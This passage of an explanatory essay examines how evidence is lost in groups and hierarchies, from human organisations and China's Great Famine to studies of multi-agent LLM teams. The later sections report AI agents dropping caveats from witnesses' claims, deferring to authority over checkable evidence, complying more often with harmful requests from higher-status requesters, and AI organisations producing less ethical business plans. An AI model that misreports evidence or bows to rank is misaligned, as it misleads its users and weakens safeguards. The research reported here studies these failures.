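Larger groups did worse, with groups of three right 51% of the time and groups of seven only 2%. Some decline would be expected if the answer depends on every agent's fact. If each fact had an 80% chance of coming up, all of them would come up 51% of the time with three agents and 21% with seven. The actual drop was much steeper, but Li and colleagues tested groups of seven on only five tasks. Tausczik and Huang found in *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles* that medium-sized online discussions among people worked best. In larger ones, with up to 32 participants, people brought up more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

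### When to trust a lone source

Newer models can do much better. In its August 2026 report on multi-agent systems, Anthropic describes tests in which groups of four Claude agents chose between two options in situations like hiring or buying property. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, whichever model it ran on.

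To solve these tasks, an agent has to realise that its private fact is decisive, and the others have to believe it over an apparent consensus. But agents who readily believe a lone source are easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

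Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical in general would protect them from liars but make them worse at hidden profiles, and that making them more trusting would do the opposite. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report an experiment that varied how sceptical the agents were. Since Mythos 5 did well at both tasks, a capable agent may be able to avoid much of the trade-off by working out which sources to trust.

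### What agents need to tell one another

A group can also lose evidence when everyone speaks up but reports conclusions instead of facts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly gives a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order, whichever type it has seen. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, but they can settle the question by exchanging the connector types.

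Chu and Shen call the information that probability reports leave out the reporting loss. If H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer, given everything that all agents already know, then

reporting loss = H(answer | exact probability reports) − H(answer | all private facts)

For the connectors, this is log 2 − 0, or one bit. In a harder version with several product requirements, the system was right in 44 of 60 cases when software combined the agents' probabilities, and in all 60 when a language model received the underlying facts. The models were small, but a more capable model couldn't recover information missing from the reports.

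Probability reports can be enough when the facts are independent given the right answer, as they are for the committee of nine. The five shared facts justify 98.6% confidence in B, but each member reports only 96.7%, so each must have a private fact for A. Anyone who knows the 98.6% figure can correct for the shared facts, which all nine reports include, and find that A has a 96.7% chance of being better. Averaging the reports would leave the committee 96.7% confident in B. Chu and Shen used the same kind of correction with three agents who read sensors that were right 70% of the time. It gave the exact probability for all 32 combinations of readings with both Qwen models they tested.

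When agents can't send everything they know, it helps if the one who needs information asks for it. In another test, one agent had a table of 16 or 64 entries and another knew which entry they needed. With messages limited to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), the agents were right in all 100 cases when the second agent asked for the entry, but in 74 when the first agent sent as many entries as would fit. The advantage disappeared when software compressed the whole table to fit the limit.

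Even a complete message can be hard to use. When the larger Qwen model received a compressed table of 1,024 entries, it answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases. When it was allowed up to eight times as much reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly.

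## How information changes on its way up a hierarchy

Agents who exchange conclusions instead of facts can lose evidence, and in a hierarchy this can happen at every level. A manager who hears from ten people usually passes one summary to her boss. Some information disappears even when everyone is honest, and more disappears when people expect their superiors to judge them by what they report.

### Voting in layers

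In the first example, nine agents each had a signal that was right 70% of the time, and a single majority vote among all nine was right 90.1% of the time. In a hierarchical version, the same agents are divided into three groups of three. Each group takes a majority vote and reports its verdict, and the majority of the three verdicts becomes the final answer.

A group of three is right with probability 0.784. The chance that at least two of the three groups are right is

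3 × 0.784² × 0.216 + 0.784³ = 88.0%

The loss comes from close votes. Suppose five agents have correct signals and four have wrong ones.

| Group | Correct signals | Wrong signals | Group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Wrong |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Wrong |

Two of the three verdicts are wrong, so four agents have outvoted five. This happens in 27 of the 126 arrangements of a five-to-four split, and never when the split is wider. A majority of five is right 70% of the time, so overturning it usually replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

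A group's verdict doesn't show how large its majority was. The signals in a unanimous group support its answer by odds of nearly 13 to 1, while the odds are only 7 to 3 in a group that splits two to one, but both groups send the same kind of report. If each group reported its vote count, whoever combined the reports could recover the 90.1% accuracy. Written summaries, including those AI agents write of other agents' findings, can lose caveats in the same way.

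Extra layers make this worse. When 27 agents vote in groups of three, through three layers, they are right 96.0% of the time, compared with 98.6% in a single vote of all 27. That is nearly three times as many errors, and eight agents can outvote the other 19. But nobody in this hierarchy has to read more than three reports, which may justify the extra errors.

### Approval in series and in parallel

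Organisations often pass a proposed project from one reviewer to the next instead of voting on it. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of doing this. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs the approval of both reviewers. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can accept it, and a project that one turns down goes to the other. Reviewers tell each other only whether they think a project is good, even if they know more.

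If a single reviewer accepts a project with probability p, two reviewers in series accept it with probability p², and two in parallel with probability p(2−p). Suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The last column of the table assumes that half of the projects are good, each good one earns $1 million, and each bad one loses $1 million.

| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Net gain per 100 proposals |
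|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | $25.0 million |
| Two in series | 64% | 9% | $27.5 million |
| Two in parallel | 96% | 51% | $22.5 million |

The two arrangements differ only when the reviewers disagree, in which case the series rejects the project and the parallel arrangement accepts it. The reviewers disagree about 32% of the good projects and 42% of the bad ones. A disputed project is therefore bad 57% of the time, and the series does better by rejecting it. If good projects earned $2 million each, disputed projects would be worth accepting on average, and the parallel arrangement would earn $70.5 million, compared with $59.5 million for the series.

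When the possible gains and losses balance, as in the table, a series is better under Sah and Stiglitz's condition if a reviewer is more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one. This is because a series reviews accepted projects again. If the opposite is true, a parallel arrangement is better because it gives rejected projects another review.

A long chain of approval can reject most good projects even when no reviewer is especially strict. With five reviewers in series, only 33% of good projects and 0.2% of bad ones are approved.

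Combining the two arrangements can reduce both kinds of mistake. If a project needs approval from only one of two chains, each with two reviewers, the organisation accepts 87% of good projects and 17% of bad ones. Replacing each reviewer with a copy of the whole structure gives 16 reviewers, who together accept 94% of good projects and 6% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that screening approaches perfection as this step is repeated, provided the reviewers' judgments are better than random. The obstacle is cost, because perfect screening would require an infinite number of reviewers. Sah (1991) draws a rough analogy with a theorem about building reliable systems from unreliable components, which also requires an infinite number of components.

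If all four reviewers examine every project, a committee that requires three votes out of four does better than the two chains. It accepts 82% of good projects and 8% of bad ones, for a net gain of $36.8 million, compared with $34.9 million for the chains. But a chain saves work, because the second reviewer in a two-person chain sees only the 55 projects in every 100 that the first one accepted.

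These calculations assume that the second reviewer judges each project for herself, by the same standard as the first. She may be tempted to rely on the first reviewer's approval instead, since 73% of the projects that reach her are good, compared with half of the original proposals. If she does, the organisation pays for a second review that makes its decisions no more accurate.

### Yes men

Sah and Stiglitz deliberately left out incentives, so their reviewers make mistakes but have no reason to mislead anyone. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied workers who do have such a reason. A boss needs an estimate, such as the cost of a project. A worker can produce a good one by working hard, and the boss has a rougher one. *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that if nobody will ever know more about the true figure, the boss can judge the worker only by how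 close his estimate comes to hers. Rewarding closeness encourages him to work, because accurate estimates tend to agree, but it also encourages him to find out what she thinks.

Suppose the worker's estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of $10,000 and the boss's has one of $20,000. He works out that the project will cost $100,000, but something she said suggests that she expects $130,000. Such hints are typically off by $10,000 from her actual opinion. If all the errors are normally distributed and independent, his best prediction of her figure is

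(100,000 + 5 × 130,000) / 6 = $125,000

He gives the hint five times as much weight as his own estimate because the hint is a much better guide to her opinion. He therefore reports $125,000, although his own evidence points to $100,000.

A boss who understands this can only partly correct for it. Five-sixths of the report is her subordinate's guess at her own opinion, so she can subtract that opinion and scale up the rest. But she doesn't know exactly what hint of her opinion he picked up, and scaling up multiplies the hint's error by five. The result is typically off by about $51,000, which makes it less informative than her own rough estimate.

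| What the boss combines with her own estimate | Typical error of the result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000 |
| A hard-working worker's shaded report, after correction | $18,600 |
| An honest report from a less careful worker (typical error $15,000) | $12,000 |
| An honest report from a hard-working worker | $8,900 |

The correction removes any systematic bias but can't restore the lost information. Both people have reasoned well, but the organisation can hardly use the careful research it paid for.

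Weaker incentives can therefore be better. A worker on a fixed salary gains nothing by guessing the boss's opinion, though he also has less reason to work hard. In the example, an honest but less careful report is far more useful to the boss than a careful but slanted one. Prendergast shows that firms may do best to drop incentive contracts to keep workers honest. He also finds that the wish to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised.

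*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that an optimally designed "integrity contract" can secure both effort and honesty, so firms may not have to choose between them. In the example, the boss could ask the worker to state his own estimate and the hint separately, and pay him according to how close the one-to-five mixture of the two comes to her figure. He would lose nothing by stating both truthfully, but he wouldn't gain anything either.

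Prendergast's model also has trouble explaining how real bosses behave. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias points out that a boss in the model should hide her opinion until the last possible moment, whereas bosses with yes men usually make their opinions clear. One possible reason, according to the post, is that each boss has her own boss, who sees a manager as incompetent if she disagrees with her subordinates. That seems plausible, but the post offers no data.

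Advisers can also distort reports in ways other than conforming to the boss. In *On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022), paying an adviser to do research gives her a reason to exaggerate her findings about expensive projects and play down her findings about cheap ones. Her client does best by committing in advance to ignore extreme recommendations about expensive projects and mild recommendations about cheap ones.

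Distortions can add up over several levels. Suppose someone at the bottom estimates a cost of $100,000, the director expects $200,000, and each of three people in between moves the figure halfway towards what the director expects. The estimate becomes $150,000, then $175,000, then $187,500, so seven-eighths of the disagreement is gone by the time the figure reaches the director.

### Grain reports in China's Great Famine

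Between 16 and 30 million people died in China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) argue in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* that the central government organised no systematic relief for two years because local officials had reported harvests that didn't exist.

The officials had strong reasons to exaggerate. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for very rapid economic growth. Mao promoted enthusiasts, while cautious officials, including some provincial leaders, lost their posts. Local officials competed to report miraculous yields. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed to have grown about 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare, and by late September the record claim was 64 tonnes, from Qinghai. All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' figures overstated their grain output that year, by amounts ranging from 13% in Jilin to 308%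 in Shandong, which reported 50 million tonnes but had harvested about 12 million.

The leaders knew that the reports were inflated, but not by how much. In November 1958 the vice premier in charge of agriculture allowed for exaggeration and estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. In Prendergast's model, a rational superior corrects for the distortion, so it doesn't bias her decisions on average. Fan and colleagues suggest that Mao failed to correct enough because of wishful thinking. The officials may have responded rationally to their incentives, but not everyone in the hierarchy reasoned well.

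The government had no other way to check the reports systematically. It had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. It also controlled the press, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. Local governments controlled the statistical offices. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial directors to report whatever figures would please their leaders, and to keep the real ones in case the central government asked for them.

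In 1959 grain output fell by 15%, but the state took at least 10% more grain from the provinces than in 1958. It exported 4.16 million tonnes, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. The area sown with grain shrank by about a tenth, partly because Mao had proposed resting the land given the expected surplus.

### Inferring what officials knew

Fan and colleagues inferred what Beijing knew in 1959 from how officials used the grain they controlled. The central government decided how much grain each province sent elsewhere. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain collected in their province to sell back to villages in need. If officials at either level knew about a shortage, the amounts they set should have changed in response.

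Fan and colleagues tested this with provincial data from 1954 to 1966. The table shows the estimated change in each use of grain, in tonnes, for every 100 tonnes that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

| Year | Sent out of the province | Sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3 (could be chance) | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 (could be chance) | +15 |
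| 1960 | −4 (could be chance) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined harvests in several provinces, the central government took less grain from the provinces that had lost the most. It did not do this in 1959 and 1960, even though provincial officials were already sending more grain back to the villages. Fan and colleagues also measured the famine by deaths and missing births, and found that the worst-hit provinces by these measures sent out significantly more grain in 1959.

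### Ignorance or inflexibility

Another explanation of China's Great Famine doesn't require anyone to have lied. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, Meng, Qian and Yared found that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive, and that more people died in regions that produced more food per person, the reverse of the usual pattern. They explain both findings by arguing that the planned economy couldn't easily collect and respond to new information when harvests fell across the country.

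In a hypothetical example, two regions with equal populations each need 50 units of food. The government expects one to produce 100 units and the other 60, so it sets quotas of 50 and 10, which would leave each region with exactly enough. Both harvests then come in 20% below expectations, but the quotas stay the same. The richer region produces 80 units, hands over 50 and keeps 30. The poorer one produces 48, hands over 10 and keeps 38. Together they have grown 128 units, more than the 100 they need, but both go hungry and the richer region suffers more.

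Fan and colleagues reply that the system adjusted to bad harvests in 1954, 1956 and 1961, so rigid quotas can't explain why it failed to adjust in 1959 and 1960. This is a good argument, but in 1958 the government began to set each province's net grain contribution based on its 1957 level. Transfers may have stopped responding to harvests because of these new contracts, whatever the leaders knew. The contracts alone wouldn't explain why the worst-hit provinces sent out more grain in 1959 than they used to.

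The method also assumes that the leaders would have acted if they had known. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao couldn't have accepted millions of peasant deaths, since peasants were the Communist Party's base and famines had brought down earlier dynasties. But they also mention that a few reports of shortages reached the central government in 1959. The government told local officials to find their own solutions, and some months later the officials reported that they had the problem under control. It is therefore hard to say how much of the leaders' inaction came from ignorance.

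Events after better information reached Beijing support Fan and colleagues' account. In late 1960, after news of mass deaths in one prefecture reached the capital, Mao asked colleagues to visit different regions and sent his own security guards to their home villages to report back. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province in early 1961. That year the government cut procurement and increased grain imports from 66,000 tonnes to 5.8 million. Fan and colleagues estimate that famine deaths fell from 10.1 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1961.

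The two explanations overlap, because a planner who receives false reports also can't respond to a bad harvest. False reports very probably made the famine worse. The evidence doesn't show how many people would still have died under the same quotas if the reports had been honest.

### The odds of losing a Space Shuttle

Estimates can also differ greatly between levels of an organisation where nobody fears a purge. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

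Past experience supported the engineers' estimate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. The Shuttle eventually flew 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster. The chance of losing at least two Shuttles in 135 missions is about 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but about one in a million if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

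Feynman also collected separate estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Managers were the most optimistic, as one would expect if bad news got lost on the way up. But the manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than those at Marshall, so rank doesn't fully explain the differences.

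Feynman offered two possible reasons for the managers' figure but didn't settle which was true. The managers may have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, in which case the distortion happened between NASA and the government. Or they may have believed the figure, which would mean that they and their engineers were barely communicating.

His account of the safety rules suggests how sincere people could have become so confident. At first, NASA seems to have certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice that long without failing. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit, with no safety margin. Officials also argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.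 Someone further up who heard only that the engines met the certification rules wouldn't know how much the rules had changed.

The rubber seals whose failure destroyed Challenger had a similar history. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which seals had failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

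He found no such decline in the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested every new version as if it were a customer looking for the programmers' mistakes, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. This suggests that an independent check can protect standards even in the same agency and under the same pressure to launch. But this is only one comparison, and programmers can test software repeatedly without risking an engine.

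### What hierarchy is good for

Hierarchies also reduce communication, because a tree needs far fewer links than a complete network. A leader can settle a disagreement without waiting for consensus, which matters when a team has to act together quickly. But each extra level adds decision time, which reduces that advantage.

Sah and Stiglitz argue that a hierarchy can be worse than a decentralised organisation, even though its leader can choose to let subordinates decide. A leader with the right to intervene also has a duty to do so when necessary, and must therefore keep collecting information to know when that is. Delegation is equivalent to decentralisation only if the leader makes a firm commitment never to intervene.

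In *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and mortality in high-stakes teams*, Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015) asked expert mountain climbers from 27 countries how they expected teams from more and less hierarchical cultures to differ. The climbers expected teams from more hierarchical cultures to coordinate better, but they also expected members of those teams to share less information and feel less safe speaking up.

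The researchers then analysed the records of 5,104 Himalayan expeditions between 1905 and 2012, with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. Expeditions from more hierarchical countries got more climbers to the summit but also had more deaths, according to the German broadcaster DW. The pattern appeared in group expeditions but not among solo climbers, which suggests that it had to do with how the teams worked together and not just with a taste for risk.

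The study measured the values of each expedition's home country, not how its leader ran the team, so it can't show how the same climbers would fare under a stricter or more relaxed leader. The records also don't show whether the climbers who died had noticed a danger and kept quiet. That explanation for the deaths fits what the experts expected, but a team that is better at pushing for the summit may also lose more people because it turns back less often.

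Sah and Stiglitz describe another way hierarchy can make both very good and very bad results more likely. Suppose an organisation has two managers, each either competent or incompetent, who eventually need replacing. In a polyarchy each manager picks his own successor, whereas in a hierarchy the senior manager picks both successors. The hierarchy is more likely than the polyarchy to end up with either two competent managers or two incompetent ones. If both organisations do equally well on average, anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the polyarchy.

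Some teams keep a clear leader but give a junior member the authority to speak up. INSEAD, the business school where Swaab teaches, cites surgical teams that put a nurse in charge of the safety checklist. The nurse doesn't have to decide whether a doubt is worth the risk of annoying the surgeon, because asking the questions is part of the job.

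## How authority and divided tasks affect teams of AI agents

Engineers often organise AI agents like staff in a company. Several subagents work on parts of a task and report to a senior agent, which combines their reports into an answer for the user. The user can't tell from a fluent answer whether the senior agent considered how strong each report was or just counted how many agreed. Researchers can test this by changing the reports and seeing how the answer changes.

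### Three duties of a senior agent

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called RI-Bench. RI stands for role integrity, which means an agent carries out the duties of its role when it uses its subordinates' material. Each of the benchmark's three tasks is based on an institution whose rules give a senior person a particular duty.

- *Weighing arguments.* Two senior agents decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. An area chair reads the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply, and makes a recommendation. A program chair reads the same material plus the recommendation, and decides. In the adversarial version, three generic reviews argue against the decision that the real conference made, and one detailed review argues for it.
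- *Checking claims.* A judge rules on a US Supreme Court case. One side's argument misstates a procedural fact, such as what the lower court decided, but the case record has it right.
- *Passing on limitations.* The chair of a UK parliamentary committee writes a report from witnesses' written evidence. Two of the witnesses each make a claim with two stated limitations, such as a small sample or a short time period.

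Eight models played the senior roles in 12,392 episodes. The table gives the results for prompts that stated only the role and the task. The second column shows how often a model disagreed with the real conference after reading the paper without any reviews.

| Model | Followed the generic majority | Disagreed after reading only the paper | Repeated the false fact | Dropped both limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
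| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 35% | 0% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 40% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | 3% | 45% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 25% | 5% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 29% | 7% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 42% | 4% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 21% | 2% | 48% |
| All eight | 48% | 31% | 3% | 47% |

In a typical episode the agent opened every file in the case folder, so these failures don't come from agents skipping the evidence.

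### Did the chairs follow the crowd or their own reading?

Following a majority can be good reasoning. If four reviewers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a three-to-one split justifies 84.5% confidence in the majority. A chair might also side with the three generic reviewers solely because its own reading of the paper led it to disagree with the real conference's decision.

The second column of the table takes this into account. Given only the paper, the models would have gone against the real decision 31% of the time. With three generic reviews favoring the opposite decision, they did so 48% of the time, so the reviews added about 17 percentage points. The effect was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3.

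When Xie and colleagues removed all the numerical scores from the reviews, the chairs' rate of following the majority fell by only three points, so the chairs were mainly responding to the text. When two detailed reviews faced two generic ones, the chairs sided with the detailed pair more often than their own reading of the paper would predict, whichever side that pair took. They could evidently tell a good argument from a vague one, but larger majorities increasingly outweighed that judgement. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs followed a majority with generic reviews 28% of the time when it was two to one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one.

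A second prompt listed the chairs' duties, including judging evidence instead of counting votes. With this prompt, the rate at which chairs followed the majority fell from 48% to 28%, slightly below the 34% now expected from the models' own reading of the paper. The prompt also made chairs less likely to follow a good majority. When three detailed reviews supported the real decision and one generic review opposed it, agreement with the majority fell from 99% to 91%.

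The chairs who followed the generic majority may have been right. The real conference's decisions, which Xie and colleagues use only as a point of reference, may have been mistaken. In a small pilot, two machine-learning specialists checked the reviews of four papers. Both found the lone reviewer's individual points accurate more often than the majority's, but one judged the majority's case better grounded overall for all four papers, and the other for three.

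### A second tier that rarely disagrees

The program chair is supposed to catch an area chair's mistakes. In the adversarial version, it agreed with the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 episodes. With a list of duties that included overriding recommendations based only on a vote count, program chairs still agreed in 891 of 939 episodes. More than half of the 48 disagreements came from Qwen3.5.

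A second review that nearly always repeats the first adds work but little protection, as in Sah and Stiglitz's chain when the second reviewer relies on the first one's approval. But both chairs read the same paper and reviews, so they may sometimes have reached the same view independently. Testing a program chair that decides before it sees the recommendation would show how much of the agreement is deference.

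### False facts and lost limitations

The agents did much better when they could check a claim against the record. The AI judges repeated the false fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. The true rate may be lower, because a majority of three human readers confirmed only five of the 15 such rulings in their sample. But the judges may have remembered these Supreme Court cases from their training instead of checking the record, so they might do worse on unfamiliar cases.

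Telling the judges their duties didn't change how often they repeated the false statement, but it increased the share of rulings that named and rejected it from 9% to 25%.

Committee chairs often left out the limitations witnesses had given for their claims. For example, a result from 40 patients at one hospital could appear in the report as a result about patients in general. Someone who reads only the report can't recover the missing limitations, and the claim looks stronger than the witness intended. With the list of duties, the share of cited claims that lost both limitations fell from 47% to 33%, although Qwen3.5 didn't improve. The share of claims that reports cited also rose, from 46% to 55%.

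These percentages depend heavily on who reads the reports. Across both prompts, the loss was 39% according to the language model that scored the reports, 43% according to the human readers' majority labels, and anywhere from 14% to 83% according to individual readers' labels. The comparison between models is therefore more useful than the exact rates.

General ability doesn't predict these results well. Claude Opus 5 came first on both a general capability index and the average of the three duties, but GLM-5.3 was third on the index and last on the duties. With only eight models, this is weak evidence that general ability and performance on the duties are unrelated.

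RI-Bench also can't show that hierarchy causes the failures, because no agent without a senior role did the same tasks with the same material. A lone agent asked to summarise the witnesses' evidence might leave out just as many limitations.

### Titles and status

Other experiments change an agent's status and keep its task the same. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested pipelines in which each agent works on what earlier agents have produced. They looked for authority deference bias, in which agents give a leader's opinion more weight than the evidence supports. When the researchers signaled that one agent had authority, later agents consistently overrode plans that met the required standards and adopted that agent's position. In several cases, later safeguards also failed because agents treated the sign of authority as settling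 the question.

Deferring to a leader is sometimes correct. Suppose a leader who is right 95% of the time disagrees with two colleagues who are each right 80% of the time. If all three judge independently and both answers start out equally likely, the odds favour the leader by 19 to 16. But Huang and colleagues' agents could check the plans against standards, and a check that any agent can repeat is much better evidence than a leader's title.

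Status can also affect whether an agent complies with a harmful request, according to the *Science News* article *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026). The article appears to describe *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026). In that study, six models played pairs of characters, such as a principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous chef. In some conversations one character tried to change the other's mind, and in others one asked for something that a model should refuse to provide.

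Characters with higher status were more persuasive with all six models, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. Agents also complied with harmful requests more often when the requester outranked them, by 2.0 to 3.7 points. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. Agents still refused the great majority of requests, regardless of who made them. Some requests were mild, such as one for a dirty joke.

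Vijjini and colleagues compared each conversation with one in which the agents swapped roles, so the requester gained status as the other agent lost it. The effect could therefore come from obedience to a boss or from the way models play junior characters. A comparison that changed only one character's rank could separate these explanations.

The researchers also told the agents not to show this effect of rank. With GPT-5, harmful compliance fell to 0.2% for low-status requesters and 0.3% for high-status ones. The instruction seems to have made the agents refuse nearly everything, not just ignore rank. It was much less effective with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which still complied with 5.3% of harmful requests from low-status requesters and 6.8% from high-status ones.

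### The power to demand a rewrite

In many systems, a manager agent can also send work back for revision. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared two teams that differed mainly in this power. The manager of the hierarchical team could order up to two revisions per report, while the manager of the flat team could only comment. Each team also had a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic, and used product specifications and customer reviews to write one business report on each of 43 gaming laptops. For each laptop, the same model filled the same role in both teams.

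Five language models rated the flat team's reports about 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale for both usefulness and clarity. The two teams made only one error in the laptops' specifications across 86 reports. The hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens than the flat team.

The difference in writing appeared only after the manager ordered a revision. The hierarchical writer's first draft did not differ significantly from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary or use of hedging words such as "may" and "could". When told to revise, the writer typically kept 88% of the text and softened its claims. The hierarchical team's finished reports contained 53% more hedging words than the flat team's, without being longer. In the 11 runs where the manager never ordered a revision, the hierarchical team did no worse.

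Clarity also fell by about 0.14 points for each revision the manager ordered. This figure is less reliable, because managers may have sent back drafts that were weaker to begin with. It roughly halves without the three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision and the software blocked it.

The writer wasn't rewarded for obeying the manager or punished for ignoring it, so the incentives that create yes-men can't explain its caution. Agachan and colleagues suggest that the models treat criticism they can't verify as a cue to comply. They recommend that a team revise its work only when an automatic check finds a specific fault, such as a missing section. That seems sensible, but they haven't tested it.

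The experiments also didn't include a flat team whose members revised their work at a colleague's suggestion, so the harm may come from rewriting itself, whether or not a boss demands it. The two managers also differed in how much they read. The hierarchical manager read all the team's work after every step, while the flat team's manager read only the latest piece.

Human readers favored the flat team's reports less clearly than the language models did. Two people compared the teams' reports about 20 laptops without knowing which team had written each one. Excluding one tie, they chose the flat team's report in 21 of 39 comparisons. One reader chose it in 14 of 20 and the other in 7 of 19.

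A caveat helps if it tells the reader about a real weakness in the evidence, so more hedging isn't always worse. The committee chairs in RI-Bench failed because they left out limitations that mattered. Counting cautious words can't distinguish a useful caveat from a "may" that adds no information.

### A CEO for the swarm

Authority over who does what had little visible effect in tests that Anthropic published in August 2026. Swarms of agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. One prompt told the agents to form teams and work together, and another listed the teams they should form. A third named one agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

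The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad in all three versions. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were nearly impossible to understand. Because all the games were bad, comparing them can't reveal much about whether a CEO helps.

The choice of model mattered more. In swarms of 80 agents, those running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and those running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both completed few of them. Agents running on newer models completed most of their changes, and with some of these models they did so by rarely working on the same files.

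The CEO result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' findings because authority played a different role in each experiment. In the pipelines, authority backed one side of a question with a checkable answer. The CEO assigned work, and agents who obeyed perfectly could still make a bad game if they didn't know how to make a good one.

### Organisations against single agents

Dividing up a task can also change what a team will do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with "AI organisations", which are teams of agents with specialised roles, on the same 12 tasks.

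Ten of the tasks were to write a consulting proposal, and each task was inspired by a case in which a US federal agency acted against a company. In one, the client is a regional bank that wants higher profit margins. Countrywide Financial, the company in the real case, allegedly achieved them through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommends news articles from a collection that includes fake news, and the other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

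Language models scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave. For the news software, the business score measured article views, and the ethics score measured how much misinformation the software recommended. For the hospital software, the business score measured treatment costs, and the ethics score measured how many sepsis cases the software missed.

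The table shows how much higher or lower the organisations scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations served the client better than single agents did but followed the constitution less closely. Their proposals scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, on the original scale from 1 to 7. Some of this gap came from refusals, since a single agent that declined to write a harmful proposal got a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, or 78% of the original. When the client wanted to sell more painkillers, for instance, single agents' proposals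 averaged 5.16 on ethics and the organisations' averaged 3.42.

Human readers also scored single agents' proposals higher than the organisations', with averages of 0.72 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The readers were crowdworkers rather than ethics specialists, so their scores reflect ordinary moral judgement.

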